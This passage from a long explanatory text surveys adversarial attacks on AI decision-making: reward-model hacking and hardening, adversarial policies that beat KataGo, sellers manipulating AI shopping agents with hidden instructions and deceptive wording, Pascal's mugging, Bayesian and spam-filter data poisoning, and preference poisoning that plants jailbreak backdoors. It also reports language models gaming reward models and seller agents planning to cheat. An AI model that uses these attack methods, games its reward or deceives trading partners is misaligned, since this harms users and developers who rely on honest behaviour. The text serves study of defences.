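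These results only cover an attacker who uses the same method again. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search doesn't select bad texts that fool both reward models, so those texts never enter the training data. Beigi and colleagues found signs of this problem in their programming tests. The Llama model still cheated in 36.4% of cases after training with a reward model that had undergone this procedure, only slightly less than with an ensemble. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that both reward models had learned from the same training data.

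Their alternative is an auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer deserves its score. The auditor learns by competing with an attacker that tries to score well without detection. In later training, a language model gets less reward for answers that the auditor rates as suspicious. This reduced cheating to 18.4%, while retraining the reward model on the same attacker's answers reduced it only to 32.3%. But the auditor was fixed during the final test, and the language model was still penalized for drifting from its starting point. The result doesn't cover an outsider who can keep searching without that penalty.

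*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a way to find wrongly scored answers without a second reward model. The method steers a language model that writes good answers, one token at a time, toward answers that get low scores. It also steers a model trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad answers, toward high scores. A low score for the first model's answer, or a high score for the second's, suggests that the reward model is wrong. Retraining on these failures made reward models less sensitive, on average, to padding and to harmful words that were capitalized, repeated or misspelled. Another language model made these changes without searching for the retrained models' weaknesses, so the test covers an outsider who tries familiar tricks.

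The judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained passed a similar test. The researchers kept only the opening sentence of 20,000 solutions written by a language model and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. After training on them along with 160,000 ordinary examples, two judges accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% and 0.8% of the time. The smaller judge still agreed with human markers about as well as a similar judge trained without the extra examples. None of the ten answers appeared in the added data, so the improvement carried over to new phrases. But those phrases had fooled other judges, and nobody had searched for versions that would fool the retrained ones.

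Tamber and colleagues used a much more persistent attacker. Their search edits an answer that people rejected until it outscores the answer they preferred. It scores 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 texts. They also tested whether inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer could raise its score. The table shows the success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model before and after training on a mixture of attacks. The average number of steps is in parentheses, with failed attacks counted as 512.

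| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Swaps suggested by another language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The training made most attacks slower and some much less successful. It lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Language models trained with a hardened reward model did slightly better than those trained with the original, winning about 46% of comparisons and losing 40% to 43%.

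Training against one kind of attack often did little against another, so Tamber and colleagues combined several. For example, training only on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack, but the three kinds of edits still succeeded 85% to 98% of the time. They also found that smaller search budgets can make a model look much safer than it is, a problem that had already misled researchers working on Bayesian image classifiers.

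No method made a reward model fully robust to any of the attacks. The combined training helped least against swaps suggested by another language model, which still succeeded 97% of the time. An outsider could carry out that attack using only the returned scores, without the reward model's weights or gradients.

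## Can opponents and sellers exploit an agent that plans with a known value estimate?

A reward model scores one finished text, but an agent that plans also applies its value estimate to situations it expects to reach later. An opponent who also acts can steer the agent toward situations it overvalues, without tampering with any input. Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, is a clean test of this because both players see the whole board and the best programs are far stronger than any human.

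### How a Go program combines estimates with search

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network's two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, that chance is the position's expected utility. KataGo learned to produce both outputs by playing against itself.

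Before each move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search:

1. It follows promising moves for both sides until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet.
2. The network estimates the chance of winning there.
3. The program adds this estimate to the running average for every move on the path.
4. After many repetitions, known as visits, it plays the move that the search favours.

Search can correct the network's mistake if it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences. But if the network misjudges every position before a disaster, much of the search averages the same error. Suppose KataGo is about to lose a large group of stones. Of its 4,096 visits, 4,000 stop before the capture, where the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning. The other 96 go past the capture, where the network gives it a 1% chance, so the average is still about 97%.

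### Weak players that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The programs could have KataGo's network evaluate any position, but they couldn't see its weights. They learned much as KataGo had, except that they played against KataGo instead of themselves and used its network to predict its replies. They first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched more.

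The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The table shows how often the attacker won.

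| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps it resist the attack but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

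KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. Often the estimate didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. KataGo's estimates may be reliable for the positions that arise when it plays itself, but the attacker chose different ones. The attacker had no private information about the board and had only learned which positions KataGo misjudges.

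The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it can't be winning through greater skill at Go. People can also copy its strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Someone can therefore find a weakness in a copy of a program and exploit it elsewhere.

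### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with the dangerous ring. By May 2023, the original attacker hardly ever won. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the new KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers.

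| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, until December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate found a new weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. All the other attackers used some form of ring.

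In the nine-round defence, the defender learned to beat each attacker in turn, but not how to handle rings in general. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits had used less than 5% as much computing as the defender. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the retraining made attacks harder.

KataGo's developer suggested that its original network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost to the ring attack. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never learn that its rings are in danger.

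Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing to find situations that agents handle badly and doesn't require training an opponent. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning.

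### Sellers and shopping agents

A seller who deals with an AI shopping agent can choose the wording, price and timing of an offer. Nobody has written down the agent's value estimate, but a seller can work it out from the agent's choices. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, did this with a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, and then fitted a formula for each product's score:

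score = a × (badge) − b × ln(price) + c × (rating) + …

The higher a product's score, the more often the agent chooses it. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the score by a = 1.060, and each unit increase in the natural log of price lowered it by b = 1.623. A seller with the badge could therefore multiply its price by e^(a/b) = e^0.653, or about 1.92, without the agent choosing its product less often. That is a 92% price increase, compared with 65% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 138% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

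Only the shop can award that badge, but sellers write their own product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI agent the market shares of all eight products and asked it to rewrite one description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the best raised the share by 23.6 points. The experiment doesn't show whether buyers ended up with worse products, since a clearer description can also help an agent choose well.

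Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of such wording in money. They showed a model two evenly matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, they found six kinds of wording that each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase needed to bring that rate down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the wording. At the top of that range, a seller of $100 headphones could charge $121.40 and still make half the sales against an equivalent rival priced at $100.

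A claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" might be useful evidence if it's true. But one of the most valuable changes described one product as kept by nine out of ten buyers and the other as returned by one out of ten, which is the same return rate and so gives no reason to prefer either product.

Microsoft researchers tested outright deception. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI agents for customers search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for orders. A customer's gain from an order is

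utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items the customer wanted. If those items cost $20 on average, a suitable order at that price gains the customer $20, and an unsuitable one loses $20.

Some businesses' descriptions then included fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about rivals or hidden instructions to the buying agent. The hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them.

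But every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 100% of the time in some tests. In the least biased result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A seller who answers faster than better competitors can therefore still exploit an agent that is nearly immune to lies. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases, so a seller might gain by adding many poor listings.

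Bargaining gives sellers similar opportunities. Buecheler and colleagues cite a simulation in which seller agents got higher prices when told to open with an anchor, a figure meant to pull the final price toward it. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that a buying agent's messages depend on what it knows about its user, so a seller may also be able to infer the user's budget or tastes from them.

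Seller agents may look for such advantages without being told to cheat. *Toolflation* (2026) finds that seller agents in a market for software tools exaggerate what their tools can do even under a neutral instruction. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every seller agent planned to cheat near the end of the market, when a good reputation would no longer be worth protecting. That result concerns plans, which sellers might not carry out. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) warns that if buyers can't check sellers' descriptions, the descriptions may become uninformative, much as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

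Attackers can also use images. In one test from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), attackers subtly changed a picture of a candy watch so that AI models would process it like a picture of an Apple Watch. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than competing products.

Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, so the exact numbers go out of date quickly. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, so a seller would have to measure it again. Newer designs aren't necessarily immune. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, which returns the probability of a choice instead of writing text. It resisted most of the wording but not the strongest claims of popularity.

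### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have devised an offer that can exploit an agent that multiplies probabilities by values with no upper limit, even if its neural network has no flaw. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of simulated people if he doesn't get it. The threat targets agents that give simpler hypotheses higher prior probabilities. One standard rule gives a hypothesis a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

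A short program can describe a gigantic number. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, while 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three 7.6 trillion levels high. If the extra arrow adds 10 bits to the program, the prior probability falls by a factor of only 1,024. The mugger can always add another arrow, so the possible harm soon outweighs any reasonable doubt about his powers.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. The mugger first confirms that Pascal maximizes expected utility and values 2,000 happy days exactly 2,000 times as much as one. He then asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days in return:

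V(pay) − V(refuse) = 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99.

Pascal hands over his wallet because the mugger's promised payoff, multiplied by its tiny probability, is worth more to him than the wallet. In the same way, a project that is almost certainly worthless would score 100 with the health agency if it had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being worth 10¹⁸, and it would beat the hospital wing's 6.1. Pascal's mistake is to assign one probability to every possible promise before hearing it. Keeping that probability secret wouldn't save him, because the mugger could promise a payoff as large as 3↑↑↑3.

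**Bounded utility.** An agent whose utility can never exceed some limit B can expect to gain at most p × B from an offer with probability p. If B is a million happy days, an offer to which Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a day to him, so he keeps his wallet. The limit prevents a mugger from exploiting him with arbitrarily large promises, but a mugger who knows B can still look for a more believable offer. A million days with a probability of two in a million is worth two days, so Pascal would accept. A low limit also makes the agent nearly indifferent between large benefits and even larger ones.

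Earlier in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal considers a promise to repay 20,000 livres much less likely to be kept than a promise to repay 100. If he had treated magical promises the same way, the expected payoff would have depended on how quickly his probability fell as the promises grew. The table shows the expected number of days if the probability is 10⁻¹⁶ for a promise of one day and either stays fixed or falls as the number of days promised, X, increases.

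| Days promised (X) | Fixed probability | Falls as 1/√X | Falls as 1/X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for the last column. In a world with X people, very few can decide the fate of all the others, so the prior probability of being one of them should be around 1/X. Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty", as the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* calls it, could make an agent dismiss claims that deserve attention. Someone who could save 10²⁰ people would need evidence to overcome a penalty of 10²⁰.

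Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that extravagant estimates with little evidence behind them should barely move a sensible prior. The shrinkage formula for normal distributions illustrates this. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and a claim of size X has an error with standard deviation X. The posterior mean is then X/(1 + X²), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Bigger claims become less attractive, but only because a normal prior makes huge values extraordinarily unlikely, which the prior in Yudkowsky's example does not do.

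Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the mugger has an obvious reason to lie. A liar can name any number, so a huge promise is itself evidence of dishonesty. But a fixed discount for dishonesty isn't enough, because the mugger can offset it by promising more. If the discount lowers Pascal's probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁹, the expected value of a promised 10¹⁸ days falls from 100 to 0.1, but raising the promise to 10²¹ days brings it back to 100. The discount has to grow at least as fast as the promise, which is the same condition the prior had to meet.

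Other commenters suggested that the possible effects of paying and refusing cancel out, since a being with magic powers might equally reward people who refuse. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, likewise thinks there are good arguments that paying doesn't have the higher expected utility. But the effects have to cancel almost exactly. If the promise is 10³⁰ days and paying has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of earning them, refusing must have the same chance to within one part in 10¹⁴, or the difference is worth more than the wallet.

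An agent could adopt a simple rule, such as ignoring every probability below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this approach but admits that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A mugger who knows the threshold would look for a story whose probability is just above it. An agent could also commit to ignoring all threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* accepts that this works against Yudkowsky's mugger but not against Bostrom's, who offers a reward.

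A mugger may not need to lie or claim magic powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he asks for a pint of beer and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. Pascal can check much of this argument himself, so doubts about the mugger's honesty give him less reason to reject it. A limit on utility would still limit how much expected utility Pascal could assign to giving him the beer.

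## How far can planted data move a posterior mean?

An adversary who can tamper with an agent's data changes the agent's posterior, and so the estimated expected utility of every option that depends on it. Pascal's mugger instead looks for an offer that exploits his victim's existing posterior.

### The arithmetic of planted data

Suppose an agent wants to estimate the value θ of a single option. Its prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation equals θ plus normal noise with variance 1. After N observations,

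posterior mean = (sum of the observations) / (N + 1)
posterior standard deviation = 1/√(N + 1).

The extra 1 comes from the prior, which has the same weight as one observation of 0. With 100 honest observations that average 0, the posterior mean is 0 and the standard deviation is just under 0.10.

If an adversary adds one value y, the posterior mean becomes y/102. A planted value of 102 moves it to 1, or about ten standard deviations, and larger values can move it further without limit.

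A value of 102 would be easy to spot among honest observations that mostly lie between −2 and 2, but the adversary can plant ten values of 3 instead. They move the posterior mean to 30/111, or 0.27, and shrink the posterior standard deviation to 0.095. The new mean is nearly three standard deviations from the honest one, and the agent is 99.8% sure that θ is positive. The standard deviation depends only on the number of observations, so false data make the agent more confident just as honest data would.

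Collecting more data doesn't help if the adversary controls a fixed share of it. With 10,000 honest observations and 1,000 planted ones, the mean is still 0.27, but that is now nearly 29 standard deviations from 0. A stronger prior reduces the shift. If the prior variance is 0.01, the prior carries the same weight as 100 observations, and the ten planted values move the mean only to 0.14. Such a prior also reduces the effect of honest observations just as much, so it is useful only if it was roughly right to begin with.

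### Likelihoods that ignore outliers

A normal likelihood makes large errors so improbable that the posterior moves toward an extreme observation. Anthony O'Hagan showed in 1979 that an outlier always affects the posterior under this likelihood, however extreme it is. Philip Dawid worked out in 1973 when an extreme observation will instead have no effect on the posterior. As Hayashi (2020) explains in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, this happens if the likelihood has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but plausible.

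The difference comes from how strongly each observation pulls on the estimate. Under the normal model, an observation at distance r from θ pulls with strength r. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice, it pulls with strength 5r/(4 + r²), which peaks at r = 2 and then falls toward zero. The table shows the approximate posterior mean after ten equal values are added to the 100 honest observations, assuming the honest ones are spread like a normal sample around 0.

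| Each planted value | Normal likelihood | Student-t likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 0.006 |

Values of 100 have almost no influence under the heavy-tailed model, but values of 2 have nearly as much influence as they do under the normal model. An adversary who knows the likelihood will therefore plant values near 2, which honest sources also occasionally produce.

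Heavy tails can also fail when each record has a predictor x as well as an outcome y. Suppose 100 honest records have x between −1 and 1, with y unrelated to x, and the adversary adds one record with x = 1,000 and y = 500. A line with a slope of 0.5 passes through the planted record and changes the predictions for the honest ones by at most 0.5. Because this line fits the planted record so well, the model does not discount it. Hayashi notes that Student-t regression is not robust to outliers of this kind.

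O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of results on when posteriors reject outliers. They warn that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use.

### How much contamination is tolerable?

Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964, describes planted data without assuming that they are extreme. Each observation comes from the honest distribution F with probability 1 − η, and from some other distribution H with probability η:

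(1 − η)F + ηH.

Huber's adversary may choose any H but can only add data. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) compares this with a stronger model, in which the adversary inspects the honest sample and then replaces any fraction η of it, so it can also remove honest data that works against its aim.

Ten planted values among 110 can move the median only to about the 55th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.13 in the example, even if each planted value is a million. When the honest data are normal, Kamath gives the median's error as at most a constant times (1/√n + η), where n is the sample size and η is the fraction of planted values. Only the first term shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

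No other method can improve on this rate. An adversary who replaces 10% of a large sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 can make it look exactly like an honest sample with mean 0.25. Any estimator that uses only the data must therefore be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases.

Some statisticians build a similar limit into the posterior. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, replace the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function the analyst chooses. With Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, an observation's pull grows with the size of its error but never exceeds a constant c. If c = 1.5, the ten planted values can't move the posterior mean in the example past about 0.17. The paper shows that a single point can have limited influence on the posterior only if each observation's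 pull is limited.

The posterior breakdown point is the share of the data an adversary must replace to move the posterior arbitrarily far. For a standard normal model, replacing one observation is enough, but with Huber's loss and an uninformative prior, the adversary must replace half the data.

With the normal prior from the example, the posterior has no breakdown point. Even if the adversary replaced all 110 observations, each could pull on the mean with a strength of at most 1.5, so the mean could never pass 165. That limit is too high to protect an agent whose options differ by a few tenths, and Marusic and colleagues consider the lack of a breakdown point undesirable.

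*Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) describes a posterior that estimates the contamination along with the model, and proves that the posterior's sensitivity to any single point is bounded. The proof concerns a vanishingly small amount of contamination, so it doesn't by itself limit how far many coordinated records can move the posterior.

### Attacks that use only true records

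An adversary may not need to invent data. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) study an attacker who can only delete or repeat true records. The target is what they call an "oblivious" Bayesian, who applies Bayes' rule correctly but has not considered that somebody might tamper with the data.

Write wᵢ for the number of times record Xᵢ appears after the attack, so that 0 means deleted, 1 means unchanged and 2 means that there is one extra copy. The agent then computes the posterior

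π_w(θ) ∝ π(θ) · p(X₁ | θ)^w₁ · … · p(Xₙ | θ)^wₙ,

where π(θ) is its prior. The attacker chooses a target posterior π_A and solves

minimize KL(π_A ‖ π_w)
subject to |w₁ − 1| + … + |wₙ − 1| ≤ B, with every wᵢ a whole number from 0 to L.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. B is the total number of deletions and extra copies, which the attacker keeps small to avoid detection, and L is the most times any record may appear.

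Finding the best set of changes is generally too hard, but a simple search does well:

1. The attacker draws samples of θ from the current posterior and from the target.
2. For each record, the attacker compares its average log-likelihood under the two sets of samples.
3. A record that fits the target better is a candidate for copying, and one that fits the current posterior better is a candidate for deletion. The attacker makes the single change that promises the most progress.
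4. The attacker repeats these steps until no change helps or the budget runs out.

The search needs only samples from the posterior, so it works on models for which nobody can write the posterior down.

Carreau and colleagues tested an attack on data about 404 houses with 13 features each. They aimed for a posterior in which the coefficient for the number of rooms was zero and everything else was unchanged. With 30 changes, about 7% of the data, the attack cut that coefficient from 3.2 to 0.8 and hardly affected the one for the age of the house. It deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, so an auditor who checked each remaining house against the original records would find nothing false.

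The result of a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico was far easier to overturn. Among 16,560 businesses, the estimated effect of credit on profit was −4.71, which gave no reason to expand the programme. Making 20 deletions and duplications, equal to 0.12% of the data, raised the estimate to 6.28, with a 95% credible interval from 0.02 to 12.43, and reduced the posterior standard deviation from 6.02 to 3.22. A policymaker who checks whether the interval excludes zero would now conclude that credit raises profits.

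A few changes were enough to move the estimate because some businesses had extreme profits or losses. If the two groups were equal in size, a shift of 11 would require changes totaling about 91,000 units of profit, or roughly 4,500 per record. Deleting one outlier from the treated group pushes the estimate well toward positive values. The model assumed normal noise, and a heavy-tailed likelihood would probably have made the attack harder.

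Simulations also suggest that noisy data are easier to attack. In a regression on 100 points with a true slope of 0.3, ten changes had little effect when the noise was small. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ten changes lowered the estimated slope to about 0.05. Noisy data contain more points that go against the trend, so the attacker has more to choose from.

These attacks assume that the attacker sees all the data and knows the likelihood. Knowing the prior matters much less. On the housing data, attacks designed for the wrong prior shifted the coefficient about as far as attacks designed for the right one. A very confident prior centred on 3 offered some protection, since the coefficient fell only to between 1.4 and 1.6 instead of below 0.8. But 3 was close to the estimate from clean data, and an equally confident prior centred elsewhere would have distorted the estimate even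 without an attack.

Removing duplicates is a limited defence because real data often contain genuine duplicates, and the attacker can rely on deletions alone. An agent that receives only the surviving records has nothing to compare them with.

### Aiming at the decision

Few attackers care about the whole posterior. A builder who wants a contract only needs one option to score higher than another. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, therefore let the attacker target selected averages over the posterior. Expected utility is such an average, so the method applies directly to V(x). If U_θ(x) is the value of option x when θ is correct, then the effect of slightly increasing the weight of record i is

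∂V(x)/∂wᵢ = Cov(U_θ(x), log p(Xᵢ | θ)),

with the covariance taken over the posterior. A record raises an option's score if it fits best under those hypotheses that value the option highly. To change a decision, the attacker applies the same formula to the difference between two options' scores and pushes that difference past zero.

A small amount of planted data can change the health agency's choice. The hospital wing leads the clinics by 0.2 points, and the lead disappears once the probability of the third hypothesis, help for the worst off, rises from 0.2 to about 0.214. Suppose a firm that runs mobile clinics finds a true record that is 10% more likely under that hypothesis than under the other two. If the firm plants one extra copy, the probability rises to 0.216 and the agency chooses the clinics.

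Close decisions like this one are fragile even without an attack, and the agency loses little by choosing the slightly worse option if its original posterior was correct. The method is more worrying when the options are far apart in true value but the data contain a few very influential records. Naveiro and colleagues report experiments in which deleting a handful of observations flips a decision. Their attacker knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and the agent's utility function, which is more than most outsiders could learn. They point out that an analyst with the same knowledge could run the attack in advance to see which decisions depend on a few records.

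### Poisoning a mail filter

Spam filters gave attackers a much easier way in, because anyone can send an email. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It gives each word w a score

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w)),

where x is a prior guess, s is the weight of that guess, N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and P(w) compares how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. This has the same form as a posterior mean. The filter then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words in a message.

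The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. Training on it raises the filter's spam scores for those words, and the filter then blocks legitimate messages that contain them. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, which gives it a spam score P(w) of 0.09. After 101 attack emails that all include the word, its score is 0.68. The score of a word 40 times as common in both kinds of mail would rise only from 0.09 to 0.13, so the attack mainly affects rarer words.

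In the experiment, attack emails containing 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups made up 1% of the training messages. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough for most users to give up on it. The 1% figure understates the scale of the attack because the emails were so long. At 2% of messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

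A more focused attack blocks one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam that includes them. When the attacker sent 300 such emails to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets, though the test had only 20 targets.

The attacks in this section differ greatly in the access they require:

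| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, whole dictionary | The language of the victim's mail | Adds emails, which the filter learns as spam |
| Nelson and colleagues, one message | Some words of a future message | The same |
| Carreau and colleagues | All the data and the likelihood, but not necessarily the prior | Deletes or repeats a limited number of records |
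| Naveiro and colleagues | The data, prior, likelihood and utility function | The same |

The email attacker can't see the training data, delete anything, forge headers or label a message as legitimate. People who supply the comparisons used to train language models can have more power, because they also choose the labels.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures the effect of each message before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message, tested them on 50 other emails, about half of them legitimate, and counted how many more legitimate emails the filter misclassified when the message was included. Every dictionary email added at least 6.8 errors on average, and no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4, so a simple threshold caught all the dictionary emails without a false alarm. The defence couldn't identify focused attacks, because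 they affect how the filter classifies a message that hasn't arrived yet.

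## What does poisoned preference data do to reward models and language models?

In one experiment on preference data, about 200 false labels among 42,500 were enough to make a reward model stop favouring safe answers whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. It took about ten times as many false labels to change the language model trained on those rewards.

### From comparisons to behaviour

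Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person would choose the first over the second. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 90 choose the first. If nothing else constrains training, the first answer's reward will be higher by log(90/10) = 2.20. An adversary who flips ten of those 90 votes reduces the difference to log(80/20) = 1.39, and one who flips 41 reverses the ranking. An adversary who can only add votes needs 81 to reverse the ranking.

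Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started with. If β sets the penalty for moving away, the best policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, a lead of 2.20 makes the first answer 81 times as likely as the second, while a lead of 1.39 makes it 16 times as likely.

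Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It solves the formula above for the reward, so that the difference in reward between answers y and y′ becomes

β · [log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))].

Training puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model to fit the recorded choices. In theory, both methods lead to the same best policy, so false labels can distort the results of either one.

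Crowd workers have the most direct access to the labels. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) ran its experiments on an Anthropic dataset in which the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. Developers also have to trust everyone who contributed to a public dataset they download, or the chatbot users whose ratings they train on. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a hostile training platform that picks out comparisons on one topic and reverses their labels before the reward model is trained on them.

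### Choosing which labels to flip

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out which preference labels an attacker should flip in a simplified form of DPO. Each answer has a fixed list of features ψ, and the model gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ), where training adjusts the weights θ.

Every comparison pulls on these weights. If the model already predicts a label with 90% confidence, that label pulls with a strength of only 0.1, because there is little left to learn from it. The flipped label would pull with a strength of 0.9 in the opposite direction, so the flip makes a total difference of 1. At 60% confidence the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6, which also add up to 1. Flipping a label therefore shifts the gradient of the training loss by the same vector whatever the current weights are:

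v = β · (ψ(preferred answer) − ψ(rejected answer)).

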